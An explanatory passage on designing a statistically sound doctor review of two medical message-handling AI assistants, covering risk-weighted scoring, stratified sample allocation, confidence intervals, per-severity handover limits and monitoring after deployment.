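A's plain agreement is 98.7% and B's is 97%, so A looks better before risk is weighted. An assistant that was wrong on every message would have a weighted loss of 370,000. Dividing each assistant's weighted loss by 370,000 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a risk-weighted agreement of 91.7% for A and 97% for B, so B ranks higher. The 100 critical messages are 0.1% of all messages but account for 65% of A's weighted loss.

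### What a random sample of 1,000 would find

The service can review 1,000 messages for each assistant. A simple random sample of that size contains one critical message on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Even a sample that includes a critical message will usually miss A's weakness. A disagrees with the doctors on 20 critical messages, and each has a 1% chance of selection, so the sample misses all 20 about 82% of the time. A's estimated risk-weighted agreement then averages 97.1%, slightly above B's true figure. If the sample includes one of the 20, that message counts as 100 messages and lowers the estimate by 27 percentage points. The standard error is about 12 points, so the estimate is almost useless.

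### Dividing 1,000 reviews among the buckets

The service does better if it draws a separate random sample from each bucket, as auditors do when they examine large invoices more often than small ones. It then has to decide how many reviews each bucket gets.

Let bucket $h$ contain $N_h$ messages with stakes weight $w_h$, of which the doctors review $n_h$. If the assistant disagrees with them at a rate of $p_h$, the results in that bucket have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. Write $a_h$ for the product of bucket size, stakes weight and standard deviation. The variance of the estimated score is then very nearly

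$$\frac{1}{W^2}\sum_h \left(\frac{a_h^2}{n_h} - \frac{a_h^2}{N_h}\right), \qquad a_h = N_h\, w_h \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $W$ is the largest possible loss, here 370,000. Only the $a_h^2/n_h$ terms depend on how the service divides the reviews. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, work out what one more review is worth. It lowers the term for its bucket by

$$\frac{a_h^2}{n_h} - \frac{a_h^2}{n_h+1} = \frac{a_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)} \approx \left(\frac{a_h}{n_h}\right)^2$$

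If $a_h/n_h$ is larger in one bucket than in another, moving a review to the bucket with the larger ratio reduces the variance. Once the ratios are equal, no such move helps, so the best number of reviews for each bucket is proportional to $a_h$. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The usual version has no stakes weights, but *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives the same rule for groups with any weights.

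| | Routine | Moderate | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages × stakes weight | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Standard deviation for A | 0.099 | 0.171 | 0.271 | 0.400 |
| Product $a_h$ | 8,955 | 15,353 | 24,416 | 40,000 |
| Proportional share of 1,000 reviews | 101 | 173 | 275 | 451 |
| Reviews after capping the critical bucket | 165 | 284 | 451 | 100 |

The formula allocates 451 reviews to the critical bucket, which has only 100 messages. The doctors therefore read all 100, and the same formula divides the remaining 900 reviews among the other three buckets. Survey statisticians had long used this procedure without a proof that it was the best possible, until Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021) proved it in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*.

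With this allocation, the standard error falls from about 12 points to 0.38 for the same number of reviews.

### Planning when the rates are unknown

The calculation uses A's disagreement rates, which the service is running the study to measure. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) makes this objection to Neyman allocation in general, describing it as infeasible for monitoring AI models because estimating the variances would itself take many labelled cases.

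The objection matters little in this study. If the service knows nothing about the rates, it can assume the same standard deviation in every bucket and divide the reviews in proportion to what is at stake in each, which is the auditors' rule. The critical bucket again gets more reviews than it has messages, so the doctors read all 100, and each of the other buckets gets 300. The standard error rises from 0.38 to 0.41 points.

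An equal split works here only because the stakes weights compensate for the sizes of the buckets. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of dividing 200 reviews of GPT-5.5's answers to benchmark questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, and some groups were tiny. An equal split gave a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for a split proportional to group size and 2.41 for Neyman allocation with the true rates.

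The service can also run a pilot first. Suppose the doctors read 50 messages from each of the three larger buckets and find no disagreements in the routine bucket, one in the moderate and four in the serious. The estimated standard deviation for the routine bucket is then zero, so it would get no further reviews. That would be a bad mistake, because even at a true rate of 1%, a pilot of 50 finds no disagreements 61% of the time. A simple remedy is to add half a disagreement and half an agreement to each count, so that 0 in 50 becomes 0.5 in 51. The three buckets then get 161, 276 and 463 reviews in total, close to the ideal numbers.

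Morikawa and colleagues simulated rare model errors across five groups. A two-stage plan that took the results of a small pilot literally had a mean squared error 4 to 38 times that of the ideal allocation, while dividing the reviews equally gave an error only 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. Their own method, which chooses one review at a time and allows for uncertainty about each group's variance, kept the error within about 15% of the ideal. But it needs results one by one, and doctors usually review in batches. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that optimising a single average can leave too few reviews for small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of reviews for each group.

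An AI judge could in principle replace some of the doctors' reviews, but the doctors would still have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on one benchmark. Even under favourable assumptions, only six needed fewer human labels than simple random review. On a benchmark with images, none did. One reason is that several judges accepted many wrong answers.

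### Reviewing the sample and computing an interval

The doctors decide each sampled message without seeing the assistant's suggestion, because the bail trial and the planted-error experiments showed how much advice can change a decision. They first record whether the message belongs in its bucket. Even if none of the 165 sampled routine messages is misfiled, about 1,600 of the 90,000 could still be.

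Further experts then adjudicate every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, as at Cedars-Sinai. These experts should not know which answer came from the assistant. If the service also uses an AI judge, they should not see its verdicts. Chen and colleagues also hid the AI judge's verdicts in their audit of hospital decisions.

Suppose the review of A gives these results:

| | Routine | Moderate | Serious | Critical |
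|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 165 | 284 | 451 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 2 | 9 | 36 | 20 |
| Disagreement rate | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 95% interval for this quarter's rate | 0.3–4.3% | 1.7–5.9% | 6.5–10.0% | Exactly 20% |

Multiplying each bucket's rate by its number of messages and its stakes weight, then adding the results, gives an estimated loss of 31,127 out of 370,000, so A's risk-weighted agreement is 91.6%.

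The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 90.8% to 92.4%. It is unreliable when disagreements are rare, as in the routine bucket. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval has zero width when a sample contains no errors. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) cites simulations in which 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate less than 85% of the time when that rate was below 2%.

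The intervals in the table use the statistician Edwin Wilson's method. Each interval includes every possible true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate rather than from the observed rate. In the tests reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson's intervals for yes-or-no results contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 83% for intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed cases. The serious bucket's interval is narrower than Wilson's formula alone would give because the doctors read half of that bucket.

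To combine the buckets, let $\hat{p}_h$ be the observed rate and $u_h$ the upper end of its interval. The upper end for the loss, as a share of the largest possible loss, is

$$\hat{L} + \frac{1}{W}\sqrt{\sum_h \left(N_h w_h\right)^2 \left(u_h - \hat{p}_h\right)^2}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the estimated share, 8.4%. The routine bucket contributes a distance of about 2,790 units, the moderate 2,470, the serious 1,820 and the critical none. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 4,150 units, or 1.1 points. The same calculation with the lower ends gives 0.6 points. A's risk-weighted agreement this quarter is therefore between 90.5% and 92.1%.

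That interval covers only the 100,000 messages the service has already received. The doctors read all 100 critical ones, so that bucket has no sampling error, but next quarter's critical messages will be different. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. With 20 disagreements in 100, the disagreement rate on future critical messages could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Treating every bucket as a sample of future messages widens the original interval to 88.9–93.5%. The service should use this wider interval because its decision is about future messages.

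Both intervals ignore differences between doctors and assume that the messages are independent, which may be false if some patients write several times. The service could have two doctors read each message, but the same budget would then cover only half as many messages. Yang and colleagues faced a similar choice when they tested AI-written design programs. For one system, making 16 checks on each program instead of four reduced the number of programs they could afford to test from 184 to 48 and raised the mean squared error of the overall estimate by 69%. For another system, the same change lowered the error by 58%, because that system's programs often passed some checks and failed others. Second opinions are therefore most useful in the buckets where doctors disagree.

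### Scoring with other weights

The doctors on the panel may not agree that a critical mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a routine one. The service can recalculate the score with weights that rise less steeply:

| Stakes weights | A | B | Critical share of A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 2% |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 19% |
| 1, 4, 16, 64 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 29% |
| 1, 5, 25, 125 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 38% |
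| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 91.7% | 97.0% | 65% |

B's score doesn't depend on the risk weights because its disagreement rate is the same in every bucket. A does better if each step up in risk makes a mistake three times as bad, B does better at five times, and they tie at almost exactly four. Doctors who disagree over whether the factor should be eight or twelve can therefore still agree on B, but a panel whose answers range from three to six has not settled which is better.

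The ranking depends little on the exact weight for critical messages. If a serious mistake counts 100 times as much as a routine one, B stays ahead even if a critical mistake counts no more than a serious one, because A also does worse on serious messages.

Changing the weights also changes which sample is best. With weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, the allocation formula assigns 532 reviews to the routine bucket and 64 to the critical one. The service can rescore its existing sample with these weights, but the result is less precise. A's estimate becomes 97.5%, with an interval for this quarter of 95.3% to 98.2%. That interval includes B's 97%, so this sample, which was designed for steeper weights, cannot show which of the two ranks higher under the flatter ones. If the panel is divided over the weights, the service should check before the review starts that its sample would be large enough under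 each set.

### Different dangers behind the same score

An assistant's good results on other messages can offset its failures on critical ones. Suppose a developer cuts A's disagreement rate on routine messages from 1% to 0.2%, while its rate on critical messages rises from 20% to 46%. Under the flatter weights, the routine improvement removes 720 units of loss and the critical failures add 702. A's score stays at 97.7%, although it now gets nearly half of the critical messages wrong.

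Steep weights make this harder but do not prevent it. With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, an assistant that agreed with experts on all routine and moderate messages, but disagreed on 4% of serious and 27% of critical ones, would also score 91.7%.

The service should therefore publish each bucket's size, number of reviews, disagreements and interval beside any single score. It should also separate false reassurances from false alarms and, as in the Danish X-ray study, report how severe the adjudicators judged the errors to be.

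B has the higher risk-weighted score, but A is the better choice if the service will hand over only routine messages to an assistant, because in that bucket A disagrees with doctors a third as often as B does. Using A for routine messages and B for the rest would give a risk-weighted agreement of 97.5%, better than either assistant alone.

### A decision rule for each bucket

Manufacturers have long set separate limits for defects of different severity. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a standard it has since withdrawn, divided defects into critical, major and minor. Inspectors decided separately for each class whether to tighten or relax their checks, so a good record on minor defects did not allow lighter inspection for critical ones.

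The health service can do the same with its buckets. It needs an upper bound on *harmful errors*, meaning suggestions that adjudicators judge would have harmed the patient. The urgent-care studies showed that counting disagreements is a poor substitute for counting these errors, so adjudicators have to read every message that counts towards the bound, including those on which the doctor and the assistant agreed.

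One way to set the limits is to allow the same expected harm per message in every bucket. If the service tolerates harmful errors in 1% of routine messages, a bucket with ten times the stakes weight gets a limit of 0.1%. The $3/n$ rule then gives the number of reviews needed if none of them finds a harmful error:

| | Routine | Moderate | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable rate of harmful errors | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
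| Reviews needed with no harmful error | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Messages per quarter | 90,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Decision | Hand over if the bound is met | Keep the doctors' review while evidence builds up | A doctor decides | A doctor decides |

Collecting 30,000 serious messages would take more than eight years, and collecting 300,000 critical ones would take 750 years. No realistic agreement study could justify handing those two buckets over to the assistant under these limits. The assistant can still help with them, for instance by alerting a doctor to an urgent message sooner.

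Limiting the harm per message is safer for the patients who could be harmed most than limiting the total harm in each bucket. The first three buckets each have 90,000 units at stake, so limiting total harm would set the same 1% limit for all three. A service could then hand over serious messages after 300 reviews without a harmful error, but the limit would allow nine harmful errors a quarter on those messages.

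The 165 routine reviews are too few for the routine limit, because even with no harmful errors the upper bound would be 1.8%. A service that hopes to hand over the routine bucket should require at least 300 reviews there from the start. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) covers allocations with a minimum and a maximum for each group. With the 300-review minimum, the moderate bucket would get 232 reviews and the serious one 368, and the standard error of the overall score would rise only from 0.38 to 0.40 points.

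The service also has to fix the number of reviews in advance. If it finds one harmful error in the 300 reviews, it may be tempted to continue to 474, the number at which one error still gives a bound of 1%. An assistant with a true harmful-error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Some errors, such as telling a patient with signs of a stroke to wait or renewing a blood thinner for someone who reports bleeding, should stop the handover however good the other results are. The service lists these errors beforehand, and one confirmed case in any bucket returns all messages to doctors until the developer has found and fixed the cause. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)* has an equally strict rule, which requires inspectors to check every item for critical characteristics and reject the whole lot after a single failure. A health service cannot check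 every message it has handed over, so it should also test the assistant regularly with invented messages that could trigger these errors.

After the handover, doctors keep reading a random sample of routine messages, chosen after the assistant has answered. The Department of Defense's standard is one model for adjusting the sample size. Inspectors tightened their checks after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive batches, and returned to normal after accepting five in a row. They could relax the normal checks only after accepting at least ten in a row, and a single rejection returned them to normal. If five batches failed under tightened inspection, inspectors stopped accepting batches until the supplier had corrected the problem.

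Suppose doctors read a sample of 100 routine messages a month, count a month as failed if they find a harmful error, and triple the sample after two failures within five months. If the true rate of harmful errors rises to 2%, there is a 75% chance that the first two months both fail, so the service usually notices quickly. At a rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, there is a 23% chance of at least two failures in the first five months. Such a false alarm means some extra reading for the doctors but does not harm patients.

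A model update changes the assistant that the doctors tested, so the service has to review the new version before it works alone. Blinded review makes this less work. The doctors decided without seeing the old version's suggestions, so the service can give the same messages to the new version and compare its answers with their existing decisions. This works only if the assistant answers a message directly, because a new version that asks patients different questions would get different information. The developer must also not have seen the messages, or it could have tuned the update to them. The service should therefore add a fresh random sample from every bucket it has handed over to the assistant, and repeat the tests for errors on the stop list.

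Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI medical device can get future changes authorised in advance instead of filing a full application for every update. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate those changes beforehand and then make them exactly as planned. The health service could put similar terms in its contract, requiring the developer to announce each update and keep the old version running until the new one has passed.
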